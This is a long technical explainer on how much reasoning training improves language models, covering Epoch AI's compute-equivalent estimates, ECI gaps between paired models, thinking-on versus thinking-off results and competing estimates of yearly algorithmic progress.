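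Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o with more compute, so Epoch estimated $C'$ from other models. It took the non-reasoning models of one family and fitted an S-shaped curve from training compute to benchmark score, which can be written as

$$p = \sigma(a + k\log_{10} C)$$

It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided that by the compute used for the non-reasoning model.

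An example with Claude models shows the steps, although its inputs are rougher than a curve fitted to one family. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 59.3%. It scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 67.4% with thinking off and 75.3% with thinking on. The slope comes from *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), which found that, across many developers, scores on this test rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute.

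The curve's slope at a score $p$ is $k\,p(1-p)$, so a slope of 12 points at 59.3% gives $k = 0.12/(0.593 \times 0.407) \approx 0.497$. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies on the curve, then

$$\log_{10}\frac{C'}{C} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \frac{1.115 - 0.378}{0.497} \approx 1.48$$

and the gain is $10^{1.48}$, or about 30. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. An ordinary Claude model would therefore need about $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. The same calculation with thinking off gives a gain of 5.

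These results depend heavily on the slope because it determines an exponent. The gain of 30 would fall to 15 if scores rose by 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, and would be 60 if scores rose by 10 points.

### About tenfold, with a wide range

Epoch AI found a gain of about 9 for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It repeated the calculation on the hardest level of MATH and on mock AIME, and for o1-preview and o3. The gains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

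Epoch considers this gain plausibly larger than the one from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, at least on these tests. But gains of this size are not unusual for techniques applied after a model's main training. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from asking a model to think step by step above 9 on many benchmarks. They found that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. A gain therefore means little without its benchmark. Reasoning training stands out more for the range of tests it improves than for the size of its gain on any one test.

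Epoch also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to roughly separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking for longer. It counted the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as the effect of training, then divided the total gain by this number to get the effect of extended thinking. The two were roughly equal. Since the effects multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2 each. In the GPQA example, training contributes a factor of 5 and thinking a factor of 6.

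The half of the gain attributed to training also includes some longer thinking, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes longer answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking off. Larger thinking budgets tended to give larger gains, so the total and the split both depend on how long Epoch let the model think. The user gets the equivalent of ten times the training compute but pays for 20 to 60 times as many output tokens. The compute-equivalent gain excludes that cost, so Davidson and colleagues list inference costs in a separate column.

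### Weak points in the estimate

Outsiders don't know which models form true pairs. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Epoch paired the two Claude models because Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgrade could include better data or other changes from the four months between the releases, and Epoch would attribute any resulting gains to reasoning training.

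The compute figures are also uncertain, because Anthropic and OpenAI didn't publish them. Epoch AI inferred the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o from benchmark scores, including GPQA. When it tested this approach on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. With the curve held fixed, an error of that size in GPT-4o's compute would change the gain of 9 to anything from 4 to 20. It's also somewhat circular to infer compute from a score and then fit a curve that predicts the score from the compute. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch's range runs from $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a ninefold spread that is almost as large as the gain being measured.

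Epoch had enough data to draw curves for only two model families, GPT and Claude. It had too few models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini. The gain from reasoning was larger on mock AIME than on MATH for the GPT models, but larger on MATH for the Claude models.

Another problem probably makes the estimates too low. Newer models in a family usually have both more compute and better methods, but a curve fitted through them attributes the whole improvement to compute. The curve is therefore too steep and underestimates the extra compute needed to match o1.

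The largest estimates also describe training runs that nobody could carry out. Nine times GPT-4o's compute is $3.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, less than the $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ Epoch estimates for Grok 3. But a hundred times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute is almost eight times Grok 3's, and Epoch notes that there isn't enough text to support runs many orders of magnitude beyond the largest ones. The curve also flattens near the top, which inflates gains for strong models. In the GPQA example, raising the score by ten percentage points takes about 8 times the compute when starting from 59%, and about 20 times when starting from 75%.

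Because of these problems, "roughly tenfold" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The whole gap between o1 and GPT-4o is hard to explain without a large effect from reasoning, but the data can't distinguish a fivefold gain from a twentyfold one.

### Pairs on the ECI

The ECI doesn't rely on the compute estimates, and it covers more pairs. The differences below come from subtracting scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. Some of the pairings are guesses, especially the one for o3.

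| Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Days between releases | Difference in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | o1-preview | 37 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | o1 | 27 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December version | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 41 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 125 | 7.5 |
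| GPT-4.1 | o3 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2, July version | Kimi K2 Thinking | 117 | 5.5 |

The median difference is 6.7 points. The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs are the most informative, because the models in each pair came out within a month of each other and their 90% intervals don't overlap. The DeepSeek difference of 6.6 points is probably an underestimate, because DeepSeek-V3 was partly trained on a reasoning model's output. The Claude difference of 7.5 points is an overestimate, because the two models came out 125 days apart, and ordinary progress of 6.4 to 10.8 points a year would account for 2 to 4 of those points. Google's pair shows almost no gain, but the interval for Gemini 2.0 Flash is over 12 points wide.

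Most of these differences are larger than the 4.7-point jump between Epoch's trend lines in September 2024, partly because the jump compares OpenAI's first reasoning models with the best non-reasoning models from any company. By November 2024, GPT-4o was 4.5 points below the non-reasoning line, so OpenAI's reasoning models had to improve on it by that much just to reach the line. The jump therefore measures how much the frontier moved and understates how much reasoning improved the underlying model.

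The pairs can also be used to test the difference in slope. Extending both of Epoch's lines to late July 2025 gives a gap of about 11 points, more than twice the jump in September 2024. The two Qwen3 models, released in late July, differ by 5.7 points, and the Kimi pair, completed that November, differs by 5.5. Neither gap is larger than DeepSeek's in January 2025.

OpenAI's models are more consistent with a widening gap. The reasoning models' lead over GPT-4o doubled in the three months between o1-preview and o1, presumably because OpenAI improved the reasoning training while the base stayed much the same. By April 2025, the lead had grown to 17.7 points if OpenAI also built o3 from GPT-4o, or shrunk to 9.5 if it used GPT-4.1. Qwen and Kimi were also behind the frontier, and their Instruct versions may have benefited from reasoning methods. So the pairs support a one-off gain of several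 points more firmly than a gain that keeps growing.

### One model with thinking on and off

Switching thinking on and off in a single model removes the doubt about pairing, because both scores come from the same trained network. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives results for the same model in several modes. The last column in this table, computed from its scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, shows how much maximum thinking multiplies the odds of success. If a model gets 80% of questions right, its odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Using odds reduces the distortion from scores near 100%.

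| Benchmark | Type of task | Thinking off | Maximum thinking | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition maths | 31.7% | 95.2% | 43 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 56.8% | 93.5% | 11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 7.7% | 37.7% | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 72.9% | 90.1% | 3.4 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Factual recall | 45.0% | 57.9% | 1.7 |
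| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 73.6% | 80.6% | 1.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 59.1% | 67.9% | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic multiple choice | 82.9% | 87.5% | 1.4 |
| Toolathlon | Work with software tools | 46.3% | 51.8% | 1.2 |

Thinking helps far more with competition maths than with repairing software. Software agents run their code and see the results over many steps, which may give them some of the benefit of a long chain of thought even with thinking off. That would fit the METR results from late 2024, in which o1-preview had no clear lead over a non-reasoning Claude model.

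Part of the maths gap may also come from context limits. On the knowledge and reasoning tests, DeepSeek limited the model's context to 8,000 tokens with thinking off and 384,000 at maximum thinking. A hard competition problem can easily need more than 8,000 tokens of working. DeepSeek also used a more demanding prompt for maths at maximum thinking. Both prompts asked for working, so the comparison is between a short chain of thought and a very long one. The results with thinking off are also erratic. The smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 40.8% on HMMT, nine points more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

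A reasoning model with thinking turned off has still been trained to reason. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with thinking off to the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B's answers were 2.7 times as long and still contained the reflective words typical of reasoning, while the older model's contained none. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) raises the same concern about Claude and suggests comparing DeepSeek-R1 with its base model instead. In some models, thinking can't be fully turned off, so *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) had to compare minimal thinking with low thinking for Gemini 3 Flash.

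An on/off comparison therefore measures the value of long thinking in a model already trained for it. If Epoch's even split for Claude also holds for other models, the comparison leaves out about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

A gap between separately trained models can also come from differences other than reasoning. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tested whether reasoning harms a subjective quality it calls warm restraint. Separately trained reasoning models scored 1.9 to 2.7 points lower than chat models. But in 11 models where reasoning could be switched on and off, turning it on made none significantly worse and improved three. The large differences came from other features of the models. Such features could also contribute to a gap between Qwen3's Instruct and Thinking versions.

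### Do checkable answers explain the pattern?

The gains from reasoning were similarly uneven across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks. Epoch found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the compute-equivalent gain on mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models barely improved on the existing trends in GeoBench, a test of identifying where photos were taken, and in a creative-writing benchmark by Lech Mazur. OpenAI also reportedly found little improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

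The usual explanation is that reasoning training relies on checkable answers. This fits the large gains in maths and the small ones in fiction, where it's hard to say which story is better. It fits GeoBench less well, because the answers there are coordinates, and a computer can easily measure how far a guess is from the right place.

Epoch suggests that weak image understanding holds models back on GeoBench, and that developers have put less effort into image understanding than into maths. Reasoning models do notably better on average on VPCT, another test that uses images, so the need to understand a picture isn't enough to remove the benefit of reasoning.

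AidanBench results are also a problem for the explanation. The benchmark tests creative, open-ended answers, yet o1, two versions of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all outperformed GPT-4.5, which had a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute. These are not matched pairs, so other differences between the models could be responsible, but the result suggests that reasoning can help with some tasks that have no single right answer.

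Reasoning has had mixed results in newer tests of very simple, checkable tasks. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models' combined accuracy at counting letters rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with high reasoning, though two Claude models already scored 100% without it. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested other operations on individual characters. Thinking made essentially no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks it had nearly mastered, and Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt included one worked example. Even when answers are checkable, reasoning doesn't help a model that can already do the task, and longer working gives it more chances to make a mistake.

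Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, also have answers that are easy to mark. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on three of these tests. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, but the non-reasoning models did better in every comparison on ToMATO and in most on HiToM. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking were only slightly more accurate than the best non-reasoning models at labelling specialist data. Only one of four sets of comparisons showed any statistically significant advantage, on two of five datasets.

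How easily answers can be checked is therefore a better guide to whether reasoning helps than to how much. The gains are largest on problems that require many dependent steps and resemble the model's training problems. The steady WeirdML trend is consistent with this. Epoch expects reasoning to keep helping most where answers are easy to verify, but says the gain on any particular benchmark is hard to predict.

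Epoch found that about 90% of benchmarks improved, but its sample favours reasoning models because most benchmarks have checkable answers. The gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro's two modes would be larger on an index with more competition maths and smaller on one with more software repair.

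## What the faster line says about algorithmic progress

ECI scores rise faster for reasoning models than for non-reasoning models, but the slope of the reasoning models' line includes the effects of more training compute and longer answers as well as algorithmic progress.

Researchers' attempts to isolate the effect of better methods give central estimates from about 3x to 60x a year, where 3x means that the training compute needed for a given score falls to a third each year. The estimates differ partly because some researchers study how fast the record score rises, while others study how fast models trained with less compute match an old record. The two main estimates made since reasoning models appeared leave out the compute that those models use to answer.

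### Three causes in one sum

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a shift in the curve that relates training compute to capability. Software gains multiply with gains from other sources, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) noted for hardware and algorithms. If new chips do twice as much computation per dollar and a new method needs a third as much computation, each dollar goes six times as far.

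Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a simple model of a score is a sum:

$$C = p\log_{10} T + q\log_{10} I + A$$

Here $T$ is training compute, $I$ is inference compute per answer and $A$ is the contribution of better methods, in points. $p$ and $q$ are the points gained from a tenfold increase in $T$ and $I$ respectively. The example below uses invented values, $p = 10$ and $q = 5$, for a year in which scores rise by 14 points.

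| Change over the year | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows fourfold | $10 \times \log_{10} 4$ | 6 |
| Tokens per answer grow tenfold | $5 \times \log_{10} 10$ | 5 |
| Methods improve | | 3 |
| Total | | 14 |

An analyst who accounts for training compute but ignores the length of the answers would subtract the 6 points due to compute from the yearly gain of 14 and credit the remaining 8 to better methods. Since 10 points correspond to a tenfold increase in training compute, the analyst would estimate algorithmic progress at $10^{0.8}$, or 6.3x a year. Better methods added only 3 of those 8 points, or 2.0x a year, and longer answers added the other 5.

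Counting the tokens doesn't fully solve the problem, because reasoning training changes $q$. Taking a vote among 64 answers barely improved GPT-4o's AIME score, whereas o1 benefited from long answers. Suppose $q$ was 1 before the training. Ten times as many tokens would then have added 1 point to the old model, and the other 4 points needed both the tokens and the training. Depending on how the analyst assigns those 4 points, better methods contributed between 3 and 7 points, or between 2x and 5x. When a method mainly makes extra tokens useful, there is no single correct way to divide the gain.

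Training compute can also fall while scores rise. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training a smaller model after its initial training on text. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher on the ECI, so longer answers and better methods must have added more than 12 points, since they also had to make up for the lower training compute.

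### From 3x a year to 6x

For some time the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was 3x a year. It came from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this rate with a hypothetical model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022. Training an equally good model in 2024 would take only about 1,000.

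Ho and colleagues made a new estimate in December 2025 as part of the work behind the ECI. They used a sum like the one above, but without the term for inference compute:

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

$F$ is training compute and $b$ stands for everything else, which the researchers interpret as algorithm quality. To find $k$, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and data, so their scores differ mainly because of compute. The average $k$ was 0.168 on the paper's raw scale, so a tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to about 9 ECI points.

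They then calculated $b$ for record-setting models with known training compute, leaving out models trained to imitate stronger ones. It rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

or about 6x a year.

The range around this estimate is 1x to 50x, largely because $k$ comes from only twelve models. A smaller $k$ raises the estimate because it leaves more of the improvement for $b$ to explain and makes each unit of $b$ equivalent to more compute. The Llama 2 models have a $k$ of 0.20, which gives an estimate of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models have 0.12, which gives 20x. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different.

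They also tried other methods:

| Method | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ from Llama families, models with record capability | 6x | 1x–50x |
| $k$ from Llama families, models with the best algorithms | 9x | 3x–40x |
| $k$ from all models, models with record capability | 2.7x | 1.1x–6.5x |
| $k$ from all models, models with the best algorithms | 3.5x | 2.6x–4.8x |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20x | 7x–40x |
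| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10x | 2x–400x |

Using all models to estimate $k$ gives lower figures because the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, as with the compute curves for GPT and Claude. The single regression cannot reliably separate the two effects because compute grew as methods improved.

All six rows leave out inference compute. When a model had results at several settings, Ho and colleagues used the best one, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens. The Llama models used for the main estimate of $k$ were not reasoning models, and the formula has no separate term for the benefit of longer answers, so that benefit is counted in $b$. The 6x figure may therefore include some gains from extra inference compute, though how much depends on how many of the record-setting models with known compute were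 reasoning models.

Using the same formula to convert the two ECI slopes directly into rates of algorithmic progress would be misleading. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 raw units a year in the period Ho and colleagues studied. Subtracting the 0.297 due to algorithms leaves 0.253, or 6 ECI points, which would match training compute growing about 4.5x a year. If compute grew that fast throughout, the non-reasoning slope of 6.4 points a year would imply algorithmic progress of only 1.1x a year, and the reasoning slope of 14.2 points would imply 7.7x. But starting the non-reasoning line at Claude 3 Opus gives a slope of 10.8 points a year, which raises the first figure to 3.3x. That change reduces the apparent speed-up from sevenfold to little more than twofold, and part of the remaining difference comes from longer answers.

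### Catching up with an old record

A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers reduce the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. The researcher took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and training compute from Epoch. For each of several score thresholds, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time.

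A weighted average of the lines gives about 60x a year, so the compute needed halves every two months. The median line gives 16x. After considering other evidence, the researcher estimated 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, partly because a developer who is catching up can train a small model on the answers of an existing large one and already knows that the capability is achievable. A catch-up rate is therefore useful for estimating how soon many more companies could build a model as good as today's best, but much less useful for estimating how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

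Comparing two individual models can give an extreme estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year. But xAI had probably used more compute than it needed to reach that level, and OpenAI's methods did not improve fivefold in a month.

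One commenter on the MIRI estimate raised this problem, suggesting that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were largely responsible for the result because their developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the researcher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter then withdrew the claim.

The commenter's other objections were harder to answer. The rates for individual score thresholds ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year, which suggests the method is very sensitive to a few models. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks, or trained them on text that contained the questions. The researcher himself pointed out that GPT-4 is the first model in the data to reach the four lowest thresholds, although weaker models with less compute had probably passed some of them earlier. This makes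 the starting compute too high and the estimated fall too steep.

The two also disagreed about reasoning models. The researcher thought reasoning training should count as algorithmic progress, as the Transformer would in an older study. The commenter replied that the purpose of measuring catch-up was to learn what a given benefit costs. Training compute used to be a good proxy for that cost, but a reasoning model can be cheap to train and expensive per answer.

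Two Alibaba models that the researcher used as a check show the difference. With thinking on, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, released seven and a half months earlier, and was trained with an eleventh of the compute. But it generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At the prices the researcher thought most realistic, running the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one.

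The newer model therefore cost one-eleventh as much to train but eleven times as much to run on these tests. The higher running price doesn't necessarily mean more inference compute, because the newer model uses only about 3 billion parameters to produce each token, while the older one uses all 72 billion. Even so, the training cost alone would give a customer a very misleading idea of the saving.

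By the end of the discussion, both sides agreed that 3x was too low for catching up. They also made similar forecasts about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after training with $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The researcher expected someone to reach 65 a year later with a twentieth of that compute, and the commenter expected about a thirteenth. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so the scores in its current table cannot be used to check the forecasts.

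### A single large gain in a yearly average

Reasoning training also complicates any average rate because part of its benefit may have come only once. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts that benefit at roughly ten times the training compute. Suppose other methods improved by 3x a year for two years, and reasoning training added a single factor of 10 during that time. The total gain is $3^2 \times 10 = 90$, and the average yearly rate is

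$$\sqrt{90} \approx 9.5$$

An analyst who extends this average over the next three years predicts a gain of $9.5^3$, or about 850 times. If the tenfold gain does not recur, the gain is only $3^3$, or 27 times. The forecast would then be too high by a factor of more than 30, even though the average accurately describes the past two years.

At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, the two forecasts differ by about 14 points after three years. A single tenfold gain spread over two years adds 4.6 points a year to the average rate of progress.

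Whether the first gain recurs matters more than its size. By this conversion, the typical gap of 6.7 ECI points between matched models corresponds to a factor of about 5 instead of 10. The average over two years would then be about 7x, and the three-year forecast would still be more than ten times too high.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI companies often find improvements worth about 1.2x in compute, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. Six 1.2x improvements multiply to about 3x, so a company could sustain the old rate of 3x a year by finding one every two months. About thirteen would equal one 10x improvement.

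How often a tenfold gain comes along has a large effect on the forecast:

| Frequency of tenfold gains | Average yearly rate | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.0x | 27 |
| Every ten years | 3.8x | 54 |
| Every five years | 4.8x | 107 |
| Every two years | 9.5x | 854 |

Even the first row may include large gains. The old estimate of 3x covers the years in which researchers invented the Transformer, so it already averages over at least one important design change. Without such changes, the rate might have been lower.

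Reasoning training could also keep improving models after the first jump. In August 2025, Epoch expected returns to reasoning training to stay high for at least another year, because the method was new and researchers probably still had many easy improvements to find. The ECI scores of reasoning models kept rising at about the same rate until June 2026, though better reasoning methods may not be the reason.

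### Progress at equal cost

One way to include inference is to compare models by the price of running a test. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens each model used on three benchmarks by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, covering the arrival of reasoning models.

For the models that offered the best combination of price and score, the price of a given score fell by 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7x on mock AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7x a year, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7x to 32x, so the price may not have fallen at all.

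Counting all the tokens makes a large difference. The MIRI researcher found that the price per token for a given score fell by about 82x a year. His data and index differ from those of Gundlach and colleagues, but much of the difference in their results is probably because newer models need more tokens to reach the same score.

Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or providers accept lower profits. To reduce the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to costs. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell by about 4.6x a year. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing by this leaves roughly 3x a year from better methods.

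This figure matches the estimate from 2024, but the older one measures the compute needed to train a model, while the newer one measures the cost of using it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both alongside Amodei's guess of 4x a year, and the halving times range only from 6 to 8 months. The similarity is not strong confirmation, because a method can reduce training compute while raising the cost of use, as reasoning training does.

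The cost of matching an old score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3x to 18x a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much inference, for example, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

They also estimated how fast scores would have risen if spending had stayed the same. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year among the models with the best combinations of price and score. After controlling for the price of running the test, the rise was 0.68, about half as much. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second.

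The adjustment was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. The yearly rise fell from 2.6 to 2.2 on mock AIME and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. The AIME result is surprising, because long thinking helps most with competition maths. The explanation lies in how omitted variables work in a regression. Leaving out price inflates the time trend by the effect of price multiplied by the yearly rise in the logarithm of price:

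$$1.30 - 0.68 = 0.57 \times 1.09 \qquad\qquad 2.6 - 2.2 = 1.5 \times 0.27$$

The first equation is for GPQA Diamond and the second for mock AIME. In each, the first number on the right is the effect of price that Gundlach and colleagues report, and the second is the yearly rise that the other figures imply. Spending more helped more on AIME, with an effect of 1.5 compared with 0.57 on GPQA Diamond. The AIME adjustment is still small because spending in that group of models rose only about a quarter as fast as in the GPQA Diamond group, and a term in the accounting sum affects a trend only if the underlying quantity changes over time.

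The halving on GPQA Diamond also depends on which models the analyst includes. Among the seven models that set an overall record, controlling for price left the trend at 1.00 a year, but seven models are too few to separate the effects of price and date when both are rising. On AIME, the same calculation with five record-setting models even implies that spending more lowers the score. The larger groups are more informative, but they include many cheap models and don't directly describe the frontier.

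Even a comparison at equal cost doesn't isolate algorithmic progress. A dollar buys more computing each year, so scores at a fixed price would rise even if algorithms didn't improve.

### Whether the cost of long answers lasts

Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from longer answers, about 30 times as long in his example, and a smaller part from better answers of the same length. This matters economically because a company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model.

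Ord compared the two charts that OpenAI published with o1, each of which shows AIME scores as compute rises by a factor of about 100. Extra inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, and extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so reinforcement learning would need twice as many tenfold increases in compute to produce the same gain. Matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

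Ord thinks companies could afford to scale up reinforcement learning tenfold at first because they were starting from almost nothing. If o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of training, spending ten times as much on it for o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. However, xAI suggested that it had spent as much on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Another tenfold increase would raise the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training, making training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concludes that scaling up reinforcement learning would soon stop producing gains at little extra cost, and that further progress of this kind would depend on ever longer answers.

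Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, but disputes both of Ord's conclusions. It argues that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about 5x a year.

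Epoch also distrusts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had only a few points for estimating the slopes. Better algorithms can steepen the line for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was such a small part of the cost.

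Ord is mostly writing about new records, and Epoch about how the cost of matching an old record changes, so both can be right. If a new capability takes 30 times as much inference as users can afford, and costs fall 5x to 10x a year, it becomes affordable in one and a half to two years. The cost of long answers then delays each new capability but doesn't block it permanently. Epoch warns that the fall in costs may slow, because very small models may never be good at general tasks. It also suspects that benchmarks overstate the ability of small models trained on the answers of larger ones.

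Ord's argument is a good reason to include inference compute when measuring algorithmic progress, but his exact split between training and thinking is uncertain. Epoch compared Claude models and attributed about half the gain to each. Ord's forecast of fading returns has little support in the ECI scores so far, although developers may have kept the line rising in other ways.

A related dispute concerns METR's time horizons. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divided the cost of a task by the time it takes a human. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks, which is about what a human engineer costs. He found moderate evidence that the hourly cost was rising as horizons grew, and concluded that extra inference was driving part of the METR trend. But he had data on few models and suspected that the prices for OpenAI's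 models were too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that longer tasks should cost more for humans and AI agents alike. If an agent's cost rises from $3 to $30 while the human's rises from $100 to $1,000, the agent still costs 3% as much as the human. The improvement comes from extra inference only if the agent's cost rises relative to the human's. The article uses invented data, but a separate Redwood Research analysis estimates that the cost at the 50% time horizon is about 3% of the human cost, and finds no increase in that ratio as models have improved.

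That is far below Ord's figures, which supports his suspicion about the OpenAI prices. If Redwood's estimate is right, unaffordable spending explains little of the METR trend. Total tokens per task have still risen, so an account of algorithmic progress based on time horizons would need to allow for both task length and the compute used per task.

### The opposite mistake

An analyst can also underestimate algorithmic progress by leaving out reasoning models. The 2024 estimate of 3x a year covers only pre-training up to 2023. In the example with a single tenfold gain, applying that estimate to the next two years would give a total improvement of 9x, when the true figure was 90x.

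Ho and colleagues tested a forecast of this kind. They extended the trend in frontier capability from the start of September 2024, just before o1-preview came out, and found that it slightly underestimated the next year's models. They attribute the error to reasoning models. They deliberately chose the date to make the forecast look as bad as possible, so the test shows that a long-run average can miss a new method that arrives soon afterward, but not how often such forecasts fail.

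Subtracting the whole benefit of extra tokens leads to a similar error. In the invented example, subtracting all 5 points for tokens would leave only 3 points for better methods, even though 4 of those 5 points depended on the new training.

Some progress in reasoning doesn't appear in a chart of record scores. Epoch notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much more concise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. A model that matches its predecessor's score with half the tokens has the same ECI, even though its developer has found a better method.

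## Splitting capability into base and reasoning parts: a forecast of a plateau

None of the trend lines so far levels off, and in April 2026 Epoch AI allowed its smooth curves to steepen but not flatten. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's time horizons support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They treat a reasoning model's ability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and reasoning, which each grow quickly at first and then level off. They estimate that base ability grew fastest in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026.

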